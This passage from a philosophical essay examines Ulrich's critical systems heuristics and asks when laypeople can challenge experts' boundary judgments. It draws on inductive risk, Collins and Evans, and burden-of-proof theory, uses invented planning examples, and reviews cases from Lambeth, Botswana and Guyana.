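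Mixed choices are probably the most common kind in real plans, since planners seldom pick a measure purely on principle or purely on evidence. Experts can contribute a great deal to these choices but cannot settle them. Mixed choices are also easy to misdescribe as technical. A planner might say, "We count completed visits because that is standard practice," but that choice can determine whose losses appear in the result, as the example of the 500 missing villagers shows.

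### The argument from inductive risk

Philosophers of science have reached a conclusion close to premise 2 without relying on systems theory or Kant. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the American philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly want to be surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of error in such decisions inductive risk.

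This matters to Ulrich because it applies even to the choices that looked most factual. Suppose a small study of earlier mergers found that patients with longer journeys missed more appointments, but that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large 8 times in 100. The analyst follows a common convention that sets the cut-off at 5 in 100, and leaves missed appointments out of his report as "not established". A strict cut-off protects against false alarms but overlooks some real harms, and a villager with diabetes might well prefer the opposite balance, so the exclusion is not purely technical. The same question arises about parking, where the analyst has to decide how confident he must be that half a minute is the upper limit.

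The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject a hypothesis. They can report how probable it is and let other people decide what to do about it. Likewise, the analyst could describe the study and its weakness and let the authority weigh it. Rudner had foreseen this reply and said that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted a hypothesis about what that probability is. A defender of Jeffrey can answer that we may hold a degree of belief without accepting any further statement about it, and on that narrow point Jeffrey's position seems stronger.

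Heather Douglas made Jeffrey's reply harder to defend in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) by looking at choices scientists make before they have a probability to report. One of her cases concerns tests of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats. Pathologists who examined the same liver slides on different occasions disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Classing doubtful slides as healthy makes the study more likely to miss a real hazard, while classing them as cancerous makes it more likely to lead to needless regulation. Any probability later calculated from the data depends on these decisions.

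*In Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2013), by the philosopher Gregor Betz, argues that scientists can still keep such values out by hedging their claims until they are beyond reasonable doubt. The analyst might write that between none and 300 of the villagers will miss appointments. Katie Steele's *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012) had already identified an obstacle: advisers often have to fit their opinions to a coarse scale, such as "likely" or "unlikely", and they risk error whether they round up or down. Hedging is a good policy when the people receiving the advice can use a wide range, and Ulrich should approve of it because it makes the uncertainty visible to everyone.

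The argument from inductive risk therefore strengthens premise 2 in the cases where it was weakest, but it gives much less support to premise 3. Douglas concluded that scientists should weigh the consequences of error when they make these choices, not that anyone else could make them equally well. The diabetic villager also can't object to the cut-off unless somebody tells her that there was one.

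### From "no proof" to "no advantage"

Since experts depend on boundary judgments like everyone else, Ulrich concludes that on these "we basically meet as equals". This reasoning has a gap, because people may be equally unable to prove something without being equally good at judging it. Two doctors may both be unable to prove a diagnosis, even though one is right far more often. A planner who has seen ten clinic mergers may know that the village pharmacy tends to close soon after, and so think of including it in the assessment when no one else does. She can't prove that it belongs there, but her experience has made her better at noticing what people might want to include.

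td-net's guide for researchers, *Emancipatory boundary critique*, claims more than Ulrich's argument requires. It describes the expert as "as much a lay-person as the non-expert" in discussing a solution's underlying assumptions and their consequences, and infers that those who will bear the consequences must decide. But an epidemiologist knows more than a layperson about how many villagers will miss appointments. The inference about who must decide also needs a political principle, because the fact that nobody can prove a boundary right doesn't give anybody the authority to choose it.

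Ulrich's texts contain a more modest version that does follow. He says that everyone can question other people's boundary judgments "with equal right". If expertise alone can't show that a boundary is right, experts can't dismiss an alternative merely because the person proposing it has no expertise. Premise 3 should be that, on choices about what matters, expertise gives no authority that other people have to accept. Experts keep whatever advantage they have in foreseeing effects and knowing what is feasible. Whether they must also defend their own boundaries is a separate question about the burden of proof.

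### Collins and Evans on where participation should stop

The main opposing view comes from Collins and Evans (2002), two sociologists at Cardiff University. In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, they accept that decisions involving science often need more participants than the certified experts. They think their colleagues in sociology had proved this so successfully that sociologists could no longer say where participation should stop. Collins and Evans call this the Problem of Extension.

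They solve this by separating two kinds of right. Everyone affected by a decision has political rights in it, as a citizen or a stakeholder, but only people with specialist experience of the matter have a right to contribute to its technical part. They aren't defending professional privilege, since they count Wynne's Cumbrian sheep farmers as experts without certificates. They also give scientists no special say outside their own specialisms, so a physicist who comments on vaccines does so as an ordinary citizen.

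Collins and Evans insist on the distinction because the public can be wrong, sometimes with serious results. After scientific advisers found that AD-X2, a battery additive, had no significant effect, its users and their allies lobbied so hard that the director of the US National Bureau of Standards lost his job for a time. Citizens' groups also campaigned for laetrile, a supposed cancer cure that the American drug regulator called a hoax. When Collins and Evans wrote, measles vaccination was falling in Britain because of a claim, supported by virtually no scientists, that the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine was linked to autism.

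The vaccine case is a serious problem for Ulrich. Whether a vaccine causes autism is a question of fact, and a parent and an immunologist are not equally qualified to answer it. Yet a parent who says "you have left autism out of the vaccine's effects" appears to be making the kind of challenge Ulrich recommends, since she names something the experts excluded and suggests that they could have included it. If he kept the wide definition of a boundary judgment, he would have to say that she and the immunologist are equals on this question. On the narrower definition, the parent may ask whether anyone has looked for a link, and the immunologist can answer her with evidence. The parent may also ask how much risk a public vaccination programme should impose on a child, which no immunologist can settle for her.

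Collins and Evans also warn against assuming that local people have a broader view than planners. People who live beside a proposed quarry know in detail what it would do to the neighbourhood, but they may know little about what the rest of the county would gain from it. Ulrich has no reason to disagree, since he regards ordinary people's claims as no less selective than experts' claims.

The two sides are close on choices of value. Cardiff University's *Three Dimensions of Expertise*, a page on Collins's work, calls the final choice "always a political decision" and rejects both populism and technocracy. In a later summary, Collins and Evans present their theory as an argument against both excessive reliance on science and unrestrained suspicion of experts. On choices of fact, they are right that specialists know better. The two sides still disagree about who decides which part of a problem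 is technical.

Collins and Evans's position is less secure here. They would leave it to specialists to find out whether certain genetically modified potatoes damage the stomach linings of rats, but they add that specialists may have been given questions that don't match the public's concerns, for example about what level of risk is acceptable. Someone has to choose the question before a specialist can answer it, and choose the relevant fields before anyone can identify the experts in them. Collins and Evans admit that they have almost nothing to say about how to choose the fields, though what should count as relevant knowledge is one of Ulrich's twelve boundary questions. Their stated reason for giving specialists the last word on truth within their specialism is that "this is the kind of society we like". By Ulrich's standards that is a model way to handle a boundary judgment, because they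 present it as a preference and don't claim to have proved it.

Wynne made a similar criticism in his reply, *Seasick on the Third Wave?* (2003). He objected that Collins and Evans take for granted what a public controversy is about, when citizens are often disputing exactly that. His objection fits one of their own examples, in which Greenpeace stopped the disposal of the Brent Spar, an oil platform, and later had to admit that its scientific assessment had been wrong. The admission ought to matter a great deal to anyone who opposed the disposal because of that assessment, but it doesn't refute the view that companies shouldn't dump their installations in the sea at all, whatever is inside them.

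Collins and Evans find it easy to separate expertise from politics on paper, but they concede that in local planning this may be impossible in practice. In the clinic dispute, the authority could ask an epidemiologist how steeply attendance falls with distance and ask everyone else how large a fall they would tolerate. It should still expect the epidemiologist and the villagers to disagree about which question they are arguing over.

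## What a boundary challenge proves and who must answer it

Even if expertise gives no authority on choices about what matters, an expert could simply ignore what other people would choose. The second half of Ulrich's argument is supposed to explain why he owes them an answer. It has three more steps:

4. A critic who offers a different boundary judgment, and openly calls it subjective, shows that there are options.
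5. This is enough to move the burden of proof to the expert.
6. An expert who still appeals to expertise is arguing dogmatically or cynically, and disqualifies himself on that point.

Suppose a river town can afford one flood wall. On the north bank, a major flood would do £30,000 of damage to each of 200 houses, or £6 million in all. On the south bank, it would destroy 400 mobile homes worth £10,000 each, or £4 million. The council's engineer reports that the north bank is the better site. A woman who lives in one of the mobile homes says she would count households instead of pounds. That would put the wall on the south bank, where it would protect 400 households rather than 200.

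### What an alternative shows

The woman accepts all the engineer's figures and says nothing about how rivers behave. Ulrich thinks an "overtly tentative and subjective suggestion" like hers is good enough, because it lets everyone see that there may be options. The suggestion can be subjective because one example, whoever supplies it, proves that another measure exists. In his 2001 paper, Ulrich adds that nobody can fault such a critic for lacking expertise, because expertise could not have justified the boundary either.

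But almost anything is an option in this thin sense, including counting garden sheds. As with the clinics, an option matters only if somebody could seriously defend it and it would change the verdict. The number of households passes both tests, but the woman can show this only because the engineer published the number of homes. If he had published just the two totals, she could still have asked about households, but neither she nor anyone else in the room could have seen that the answer mattered. Premise 4 therefore depends on the public having some access to the expert's working.

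The person she is talking to may also not be free to adopt her alternative. If the national government is paying for the wall and its rules require engineers to count property damage, the engineer had no choice of measure. Her alternative still shows that somebody made a choice, but she needs to take up that choice with the ministry.

Her alternative counts against the engineer only because of how much he asserted. He called the north bank the best site without saying by what measure, and by one reasonable measure it isn't. If he had said that a wall there would prevent more property damage, her suggestion would not have contradicted him. Ulrich therefore makes "Don't you claim too much?" the guiding question of a challenge, to draw attention to the gap between what someone has asserted and what he has considered. Ulrich writes that even people who know their own boundary judgments perfectly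 well risk claiming too much if they don't disclose them to others.

### A burden that nobody could discharge

Flood and Jackson say that the citizen's alternative shifts the burden of proof to the planners, who must then try to prove that their boundary judgments are superior. This version of premise 5 can't be right, because Ulrich has already argued that expertise can't prove a boundary judgment correct. If the engineer has to prove that pounds are a better measure than households, he will fail, and so will any colleague who recommends the south bank. Since every plan would fail this test, the council couldn't use it to choose between them.

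It would also be an argument from ignorance, the fallacy of treating a lack of proof for a statement as proof that it is false. In *Burdens of Proof in Modern Discourse* (1992), Richard Gaskins argued that modern debate is full of similar arguments. In *You Prove It! Why Should I?* (1994), a response to the book, the legal scholar Solum describes Gaskins's target as burden-shifting arguments that rely on our ignorance of a hidden realm of values. Solum doubts that this description fairly fits leading moral and legal philosophers such as John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin. The description does fit a critic who says, "You can't prove that your values are the right ones, so your plan fails."

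Solum also points out that lawyers use "burden of proof" to mean two things. A party with a burden of production has to raise an issue. A party with a burden of persuasion has to convince the court once someone has raised the issue, and otherwise loses on it. The woman has raised the issue of whether the wall should protect property or households. It doesn't follow that the engineer loses unless he can convince everyone that property matters more.

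Solum treats a burden of persuasion as a rule for deciding under uncertainty, which he divides into two kinds. Under "risk", people can estimate probabilities and choose whatever has the best expected result. Under "ignorance" they can't, and he thinks no general strategy is uniquely rational. They can choose the action whose worst possible result is least bad, or the one whose best possible result is better than any other's. They can also assume all the possibilities are equally likely, but then the answer depends on how they divide them up. In his example, someone who knows nothing about some ice cream gives it a one-in-two chance of being too cold. If she adds the category "almost too cold", the chance drops to one in three, though she has learned nothing.

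The choice between pounds and households is more like ignorance than risk, since the council couldn't learn from any flood record how probable it is that households are the right measure. A rule of rejecting unproved boundaries would therefore be one strategy among several, and somebody would have to defend it. The rule wouldn't be cautious here, because if both sites were rejected for lack of proof, the town would build no wall and both banks would flood. A critic also can't weaken the engineer's measure just by listing more alternatives, since naming nine other things to count doesn't leave pounds with a one-in-ten chance of being right.

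### An ordinary duty to give reasons

A more modest rule supports premise 5 better. In *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, Dare and Kingsbury (2008) argue that when people are trying to find out what is true, everyone normally has to give reasons for what they assert. They reject the common idea that in every debate one side has to prove its case and the other wins by default. On their view, the engineer took on a burden of proof when he called the north bank the best site. The woman didn't shift it to him. She pointed out that his reasons support only a narrower statement.

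Pragma-dialectics, a theory of argument that sets rules for reasonable discussion, contains a similar duty. *I Don't* (2002), a conference paper on people who refuse to defend their own views, quotes its rule that anyone who puts forward a standpoint must defend it "if asked to do so". The person who asks doesn't need to hold a rival view.

The woman could presumably also ask the engineer to prove that the river gauge works, but he could answer quickly by pointing to the maintenance records. Dare and Kingsbury explain the apparent advantage of established scientific theories in the same way. Defenders of an accepted theory have the same burden of proof as everyone else, but they have usually done much of the work already and can refer to it. A consensus is useful as a summary of that work, but it is not itself evidence.

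Their example of what goes wrong otherwise is the medical consensus that excess stomach acid caused ulcers. In 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting research that linked ulcers to a bacterium, and other doctors dismissed it. Marshall and Warren ran a controlled trial of antibiotics in 1988, but the US National Institutes of Health did not accept antibiotics as the standard treatment until 1994. The engineer may likewise cite an official manual for the damage that a metre of water does to a house, if people have tested the figure. If he cites the manual as his reason for measuring the damage in pounds, he has to show that somebody gave reasons for that choice too.

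Dare and Kingsbury allow exceptions to the equal burden, and two of them help the critic. Most countries make taxpayers prove their own income, because taxpayers have the records. Similarly, the engineer knows what his calculation left out. Solum compares two cases of destroyed evidence. When a son burns his mother's will, a court can infer that it favoured his brother. When a company shreds files under a routine policy, nobody can infer what was in them, but a court could still require the company to prove its case without them. An engineer who deleted the household figures after seeing them would likewise invite suspicion. If he had never collected them, the council would have no such reason to suspect him, but it could reasonably ask him to collect them. He can meet this burden, because it concerns facts about his own work.

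The rule for used cars is the opposite. The buyer has to look for defects even though the seller knows more, and Dare and Kingsbury think this can help bring out the truth because the seller has a motive to hide defects. The tax rule is a better model for public plans, at least where residents can't inspect the calculation for themselves. An engineer with a favourite site also has a motive to hide problems, which may be a reason for residents to do their own checking, but a buyer can test-drive the car and walk away, whereas the woman can't opt out of the town's flood defences.

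The other exception is safety. Someone who lends a workman a ladder has to show that it is safe, because we care more about preventing a fall than about settling what is true. *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* mentions the claim that a building site is safe to visit as another case where one side might have to prove more than the other. If the engineer had said that the south bank was safe without a wall, any serious doubt would count against him. But this rule doesn't help to choose between the banks, because whichever one has no wall will be in danger.

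Premise 5 should therefore be weaker than Flood and Jackson make it. If a critic names a defensible option that would change the verdict, the expert owes the critic an answer. The expert can answer by giving reasons for the unqualified claim or by making a narrower one.

### Whether the appeal to expertise disqualifies the expert

Flood and Jackson hold that a challenge can show that an expert's proposal depends on a boundary judgment, and that the expert's knowledge can neither justify that judgment nor refute the critic's alternative. They hold that it can also show that experts disqualify themselves if they keep appealing to their expertise.

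If the engineer answers the woman by saying that he has worked on rivers for thirty years, Flood and Jackson are right that his answer fails, because his experience isn't a reason to count pounds. But they write as though this disqualified the engineer himself rather than just his answer. He is still the best judge in the room of how high the water will rise, and the residents of both banks should keep listening to him about that.

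The phrase "dogmatically or cynically" also leaves out some innocent explanations. An engineer who spends his days answering technical questions may honestly mistake this for another one. He may also know something that bears on the choice. Suppose he says that the north-bank families would be out of their houses for a year, while the owner of the mobile-home park keeps spare units and could rehouse everyone in two weeks. This doesn't prove that pounds are the right measure, but anyone who cares about households would want to know it, and the woman might reasonably change her mind. He is appealing to his knowledge, but not dogmatically, because the others can weigh what he has told them. Ulrich and Reynolds quote an older passage in which Ulrich complains of analysts who hide disputable judgments behind a "façade of expertise". That describes the fault better, because the fault lies in hiding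 the judgment.

### Can a critic go on forever?

Every plan has boundaries, and Ulrich defines a boundary judgment so widely that critics could always find one to challenge. The method therefore seems to prove too much, because it works against good plans as well as bad ones.

The objection would be decisive if a successful challenge were a reason to reject a plan, but it is much weaker if a challenge shows only that someone has overstated a claim. It is not absurd to expect every planner to say how far his claim extends, and Ulrich accepts this requirement for all claims, including his own. In comments on his 2022 post, he describes the essence of his framework as a permanent effort to face the context of one's views and "to limit one's claims accordingly".

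A landowner who wants no wall could still raise a new boundary question at every meeting until the council gives up. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2002), in *A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof*, separate the question of when someone acquires a burden of proof from that of when he has discharged it. Ulrich says much more about the first question. He accepts that argument has to end at some point so that action can begin, but he doesn't say how many challenges a planner must answer first.

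The test for premise 4 partly determines when the engineer can stop answering a challenge. If the landowner can't say how his option would change the choice of site, or if no one would seriously defend that option, the engineer can acknowledge it in a sentence and move on. The engineer can also answer many challenges at once by publishing his figures in a form that lets people try other measures.

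Delay also does harm. If the chance of a major flood is 1 in 50 each year, a year without the north-bank wall costs the town an expected £120,000 in damage (£6 million divided by 50). A year without a south-bank wall means an expected eight flooded households (400 divided by 50). Even the harm from further argument therefore depends on what people count, but there is harm by either measure, and a critic who asks for another year should have to say why her question justifies the delay.

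Ulrich and Reynolds want people to test boundary judgments but never settle them, because settling them would close them to further criticism. A council that is about to build a wall has to settle some of them, but it can still leave them open to criticism. For instance, it can vote for the north bank and record that it chose to protect property, so that residents can object to the same measure when the town plans its next wall.

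### Turning the question on the critic

The engineer could ask the woman the same kind of question, such as whether her 400 households include holiday homes. If 250 of the mobile homes stand empty for most of the year, a wall on the south bank would protect only 150 resident households, compared with 200 on the north bank. Her own concern for households would then be a reason to choose his site.

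How much this weakens her position depends on what she said. If she said only that there was another way to count, she was right, and the engineer has just added a third. His question supports her original point, because it shows again that the best site depends on who counts. Saying that her view is selective too would be a poor defence of his own report, since they could both be claiming too much. But if she said that the wall *belongs* on the south bank, she made a claim of her own and must give reasons for it. According to *I Don't*, the pragma-dialectical rule makes it clearly fallacious for a person in a dispute between two standpoints to refuse to defend her own.

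She can't escape that duty by phrasing her claim as a question. In Ulrich's Guyana example, the resident who isn't sure who can adopt the new farming method also asks whether the plan will help anyone else. Her question is tentative, but it suggests that the others won't benefit, and the planner may fairly ask why she thinks so. Ulrich says that boundary judgments always need a question mark, whoever puts them forward, but the question mark excuses a critic from that duty only if she really treats the matter as open.

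### The reply by disclosure

The engineer's strongest reply is to agree with her. He can withdraw the words "best site" and write that a wall on the north bank would prevent £2 million more property damage in a major flood, and that he has not compared the effects on households. The polemical argument then no longer applies to him, because he is not treating his boundary as beyond question.

Ulrich should welcome this, because he judges a claim by how openly its author deals with the gaps in its justification. By this standard, the engineer has improved his report without changing any figures. The woman can still argue that households matter more. Neither she nor the engineer starts that argument with an advantage, and she now needs to give reasons for her view, as he does for his if he wants to defend it.

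Once the engineer discloses the limitation, his narrower statement no longer implies that the town should build on the north bank, because that conclusion also requires the premise that property damage should decide the matter. If he adds the limitation but leaves the recommendation unchanged, he is still claiming too much. Many official reports are open to this criticism because they put their assumptions in an appendix and an unqualified conclusion on the first page.

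Disclosure can also be too vague to be useful. "Other measures are possible" would be true of any report. Ulrich and Reynolds want a decision process to show people how different the claims would look under other boundary judgments. In this case, it would be enough to add one line saying that the south bank comes out ahead if the council counts households.

The engineer can disclose only the assumptions he has noticed. If it never occurred to him that some of the homes might stand empty, someone else will have to point it out. The wall will also affect people whom his report excludes. Ulrich notes that intentions and actual achievements are not always the same, so it always makes sense to ask in what context a proposal works as claimed. If the wall sends water on to a farmer's fields downstream, limiting the report's claim to the two river banks doesn't help him. He can't call the report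 dogmatic, but he has good reason to oppose the wall.

### Validity and legitimacy

Once everyone can see that measuring in pounds favours one bank and counting households favours the other, somebody has to choose. Ulrich leaves the choice to democratic institutions because he regards it as "a question of legitimacy rather than of validity".

Validity concerns whether the reasons for a claim support it, while legitimacy concerns whether the right people have decided in an acceptable way. If the elected council votes for the north bank after an open debate, the town may build there. But the vote doesn't show that property matters more than households, and a member of the minority can accept the decision and still think it mistaken. The critic contributes before the vote. Without her, the councillors would have approved "the best site" and might never have known that they were choosing between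 two aims.

Ulrich and Reynolds go further and say that there are no objectively right or wrong answers to questions about boundary judgments. The argument doesn't depend on this claim, because some answers could be right even though no method can prove them right. The woman can believe firmly that it is unjust to protect people in proportion to the price of their homes and still challenge the engineer in Ulrich's way, as long as she doesn't treat the challenge as proof of her belief.

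Letting a democratic body make the choice also raises a boundary question. If the mobile homes stand just outside the town limits, their residents can't vote for the council that will decide whether they are flooded. Ulrich concedes that the choice of whom to consult is also a boundary judgment that needs critique. A legitimate procedure can end the dispute in practice, but people on the south bank can still ask who set the town limits.

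### What a successful challenge establishes

A successful challenge establishes that:

- the expert's claim depends on a boundary judgment that he had not declared;
- there is at least one other option that somebody could seriously defend and that would change the verdict;
- the claim, as he stated it, goes further than his reasons do, so he should narrow it or give more reasons.

It does not establish that:

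- the plan is wrong, or that any of the expert's figures are;
- the critic's boundary is better than the expert's;
- the expert meant to deceive anyone;
- the critic has the right to make the decision.

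## How challenges are made in practice and what the record shows

To challenge a plan, a resident has to establish exactly what the planners claim and find a boundary judgment that the claim relies on. She then suggests a different judgment in the form of a question, so that everyone else can see that the claim depends on the choice. This is the last step Ulrich recommends. The parties first identify their boundary judgments, examine the practical and ethical difference these make, and consider alternatives. It may "become necessary to challenge their claims" only if some parties remain uncritical of their own boundary judgments.

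### The steps of a challenge

Ulrich's imagined example, set in the North Rupununi district of Guyana, shows how the steps fit together. It includes two questions, about who could adopt a new farming method and whether people would want to live by it. Ulrich wrote the example for the website of a research project in the district, and he doesn't report that anyone there asked these questions.

One of the questions begins by repeating the planners' claim that local people will benefit because they get a new opportunity to make a living. This is a good way to start because it holds the planner to a definite statement and lets him correct it before anyone criticises it. A resident who goes straight to her objection may attack something he never said.

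Next she looks for what the planner must have taken for granted, using the twelve boundary questions as a checklist. His statement assumes that people have the money and skills to use the opportunity and that they want to live this way. Ulrich bases his question about money and skills on the boundary question about whose interests a plan serves, and his question about whether people want this livelihood on the one about which visions of improvement the planners have considered.

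The resident then puts her alternative tentatively, as a question. This is honest, and it also helps her, because if she predicted that the crops would fail, the specialist could take the discussion back to soil and rainfall, which he knows far more about.

Finally, the other people at the meeting have to notice that the claim changes with the boundary. A simple way to show them is to ask the planner to repeat his statement with the missing words put in. Nobody needs to know agronomy to hear the difference between "local people will benefit" and "local people who can afford the equipment will benefit."

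A survey could establish how many households can afford the equipment, but it could only partly answer Ulrich's other question, about livelihood. It could count the people who would take up the new work, but they might do so because they have no other income and still feel that it isn't part of their cultural heritage. The specialist can learn how they feel about the work only from them.

### An invented exchange

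In an invented example, a development agency plans to irrigate vegetable plots in a district of 200 households, all with the same income. Each household would need a pump that costs six months of its income. The agency's specialist tells a village meeting that the plan will raise average income in the district by a fifth. A resident says she isn't sure who will be able to buy a pump, and asks whether the plan is only for those who can.

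The specialist might reply evasively, "That's an important point, and we'll take inclusion very seriously when we carry out the plan." He hasn't told her whom the figure covers, but his reply sounds like agreement, so the meeting may well move on. She can try again with a question that a promise won't answer, such as "When you worked out the fifth, how many of us did you expect to buy a pump?" If he is still vague, she can ask for her question and his answer to be recorded in the minutes, so that people who weren't at the meeting can compare them.

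A dogmatic reply would be, "We've introduced this method in four countries and the yields are beyond doubt. You'll have to trust the agronomists." Her best response is to accept his claim about yields, which she never disputed, and say, "I believe you about the yields. I'm asking who will have a pump." If she lets him draw her into an argument about yields, she will probably lose, and her neighbours will remember that she lost.

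A good reply would be: "The rise of a fifth is an average. I assumed that 50 households would buy a pump and raise their incomes by 80 per cent. I assumed no change for the other 150, and I should have said so." His arithmetic was right, because 80 per cent for a quarter of the households is 20 per cent overall. But everyone at the meeting now knows that, on his assumptions, the plan does nothing for three households in four, and they can discuss whether to accept that, set up a loan fund or ask for a different plan.

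If the agency intends to lend a pump to every household, the specialist can also answer her by pointing to the line in the budget. Her question would have been useful even though the answer went against what she suspected. Another resident could still ask whether families who have always lived by fishing want to grow vegetables for sale, and the specialist could best answer that by asking them.

### Other ways of asking

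Ulrich and Reynolds describe four forms of challenge: a suggestion, a doubt, a contradiction and a "what if" question. In their example of a suggestion, the speaker says that she sees young people as beneficiaries but doesn't find them in the plan. A contradiction is the riskiest form for a layperson because it gives her a claim of her own to defend.

In the comments under Ulrich's 2022 post, a reader named Christian describes a technique from his teaching and workshops. Participants ask an expert how things are, let him finish, and then ask, "Is what you just said how it should be?" The technique is easy to remember, and it moves the expert from a topic he has prepared to one on which he has no special authority.

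Christian also recalls an example of Ulrich's in which an engineer tells the inhabitants of a valley that they will all benefit economically from a dam. Somebody asks how he knows the way the benefits will be distributed, and it turns out that he has only assumed it. This question is even easier to ask than the ones about Guyana, because the questioner doesn't have to propose an alternative. But it relies on the engineer not knowing the answer. If he has a study of who will gain, he can produce it, and the questioner then has to ask what the study left out.

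Ulrich advises people to say what they mean in normal language, because constantly talking about "boundary judgments" might irritate others. He also writes that, in his experience, the "mask of expertise" slips quickly once an audience sees that hired experts are relying on value-laden assumptions they can't justify. He doesn't cite a specific case, and only a record of real challenges could confirm this claim about how audiences behave.

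### Who asked the questions

In most of the cases that Ulrich, Reynolds, and Flood and Jackson describe, an analyst or researcher asked the boundary questions. None of the cases shows a person affected by a real plan using these questions to challenge the plan's experts in public.

| Case | Who asked | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Chile and Puget Sound, in Ulrich's 1983 book | Ulrich | Ulrich, in maps he drew up himself |
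| Lambeth, London, 1991 | Flood and Jackson | Flood and Jackson, from material gathered earlier |
| Botswana, 1990s | Reynolds, as evaluator | 78 people connected with three projects |
| North Rupununi, Guyana, 2005–07 | Researchers | 18 participants |
| Christian's teaching and workshops | Participants | An expert |

Ulrich's own two cases, the Chilean and American plans in his 1983 book, were exercises in analysis. Ulrich and Reynolds say he drew an "ideal map" of how he thought each situation ought to be and an "actual map" of the boundary judgments built into it. This can show that an outsider can find a plan's assumptions, but the outsider in both cases was Ulrich, who had invented the method. Flood and Jackson, who admired the theory, called the examples "underdeveloped" and wrote in 1991 that there was "scant record" of the framework in use.

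### Police strategy on knives in Lambeth

Flood and Jackson wanted to add to that record, so they asked the twelve boundary questions about a proposal for tackling knife-carrying in Lambeth, a London borough where it was a serious problem. The Metropolitan Police were discussing a "multiagency approach", in which local organisations would meet in neighbourhood forums to work on preventing crime.

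Flood and Jackson applied Ulrich's framework to a study in Lambeth after the fact. The original study, carried out with a police chief superintendent, T. Brydges, used soft systems methodology, in which people compare their different views of a situation and look for changes that all of them can accept. The method struggled because the parties had no common basic interest on which they could compromise, and Flood and Jackson explored how Ulrich's framework might have done better. They used only its checklist and answered the questions themselves, as far as their knowledge of the situation allowed. Their article also explains the polemical employment of boundary judgments, but nobody in Lambeth used it, so the study is no evidence that citizens can.

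The original study had identified twelve groups with a part in the problem: the Home Office, the police, trade organisations, shops that sold weapons, the media, the Crown Prosecution Service, the Lambeth Consultative Group, a pressure group called WHY, people who carried knives or attacked others with them, young people, schools, and magistrates. Their views diverged widely. Senior police officers wanted a lower standard of suspicion for stopping and searching people. Community liaison officers thought education was the long-term answer. Prosecutors complained that the police often gave them too little information to show someone had intended to use a weapon.

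The people who carried knives were hard to reach. The closest contact came through youth clubs, Afro-Caribbean clubs and youth custody centres. At two clubs, young people said they were afraid of being attacked and that carrying a knife brought status. The education authority refused a request for discussions with children in schools.

The questions about success and control produced some of the most informative answers. The police had traditionally judged their work by crime statistics, which leave out crimes that people don't report, for example because they fear reprisals. When Flood and Jackson asked who could change that measure, they named the police, who decide when a crime counts as cleared up, and the Home Office, which can have the law amended. They also named the media, because they influence what the public regards as success. People who looked only at the official chain of command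 would probably have missed the media's role.

On legitimacy, Flood and Jackson concluded that people who carried knives had little chance to influence a strategy that was largely about them. The police were likely to plan the meetings and have some say over who attended, so the proposal might remain a police scheme despite its name and the good intentions behind it. Flood and Jackson then tried a different boundary, treating the attacker as one of the people the strategy should serve. That shifted attention to the conditions that lead to attacks, including unemployment, bad housing and differences of class and race. Their table of answers lists the attacker as an expert because he knows those conditions at first hand.

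The people who carried knives were already among the twelve groups, but the checklist gave Flood and Jackson a reason to move them from "the problem" to the people with a claim on the solution. Many residents of Lambeth would have objected to this, and a victim of a knife attack might have asked why her attacker should count as a client. Flood and Jackson intended to repeat the exercise from other groups' standpoints and invited readers to continue it, but their article covers only this one alternative, in outline.

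They acknowledged the main practical gap, writing that it was "perfectly possible" to use the questions to reveal what a design takes for granted, but not clear how to turn the findings into action. They don't report that the police changed anything as a result.

### An evaluation in Botswana

Reynolds used the framework in the 1990s to evaluate three projects in rural Botswana. All three were supposed to give local people a larger part in planning how to use land, water and wildlife. He first wrote down his ideal version of such planning, in which the rural poor, future generations and nature would benefit, and the people who shared the communal land would make the decisions.

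In practice, government departments were the immediate beneficiaries, foreign donors controlled much of the money, consultants supplied the expertise, and non-governmental organisations spoke for the poor. Reynolds interviewed 78 people connected with the projects. He asked what they saw as their own role, main concerns and main obstacles, and then asked about everyone else's, rather than reading them the checklist.

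Reynolds's findings have the form of good boundary challenges. One project measured its success by how many people took part and how many self-help schemes they started. Without disputing the counts, Reynolds asked whether taking part would make anyone less poor, given that a large body of evidence linked rural poverty to the fencing of communal land since the mid-1970s. Another project counted the community schemes it had set up, and he asked whether these served the very poor at all. In both cases the project could succeed by its own measure while the poorest people lost access to land.

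The rural poor didn't make these challenges themselves. When identifying interviewees, Reynolds let government departments stand in for them, and he expected non-governmental organisations to represent them where the departments failed to. He recorded this assumption in his notes, as Ulrich asks analysts to do, but the assumption gave the people with most at stake only a marginal part in the inquiry. Ulrich and Reynolds themselves call this use of the framework largely "expert-driven".

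Reynolds invited everyone he had interviewed to comment on his interim reports in their own language, and the reports drew considerable feedback. More than 50 people from the three projects came to a seminar at the University of Botswana. Ulrich and Reynolds's account doesn't mention any project that changed its measure of success. The account is also Reynolds's assessment of his own work.

### A trial in the North Rupununi

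ECOSENSUS, the 18-month project for which Ulrich wrote his model questions, came closer to giving affected people the method to use themselves. Its main aim was to develop software that would let remote communities take part over the Internet in decisions about their environment. The communities included the Makushi, an indigenous people whose land attracts timber, gold and fishing interests. Ulrich and Reynolds also hoped to teach them boundary critique.

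The researchers asked 18 participants in Guyana to use the boundary questions to voice their concerns about plans for the Rupununi wetlands. One participant wrote that project managers and, to some extent, field researchers were making the decisions, and gave the example that nobody was collecting data on water quality because the testing kit was broken. Another thought that a villager who wanted to earn money to send his children to school should be able to use the area's natural resources. A third wanted the district's development board to decide.

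These are sensible remarks, and the one about the testing kit could easily become a challenge. A resident might ask the managers how they can call the wetlands well managed if nobody is measuring the water. But the trial showed only that people in the district could say something relevant when researchers gave them the questions. It couldn't show whether they could have defended their views against a planner, because they didn't have to face one.

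Ulrich and Reynolds acknowledge several problems with the project. They had promised their sponsor software, so they began with the tools before finding out what the intended users needed. They were short of time, staff and Internet access, and the project ended before they had finished their training course. The Makushi participated less than Ulrich and Reynolds had hoped. They still believe the framework made a difference, because the project gradually shifted from technical matters to questions such as whose concerns the land-use maps should show. They may be right, but they had no similar project without the framework for comparison, and a team that spends 18 months talking to residents might shift its focus in the same way without it.

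### Software, teaching and other uses

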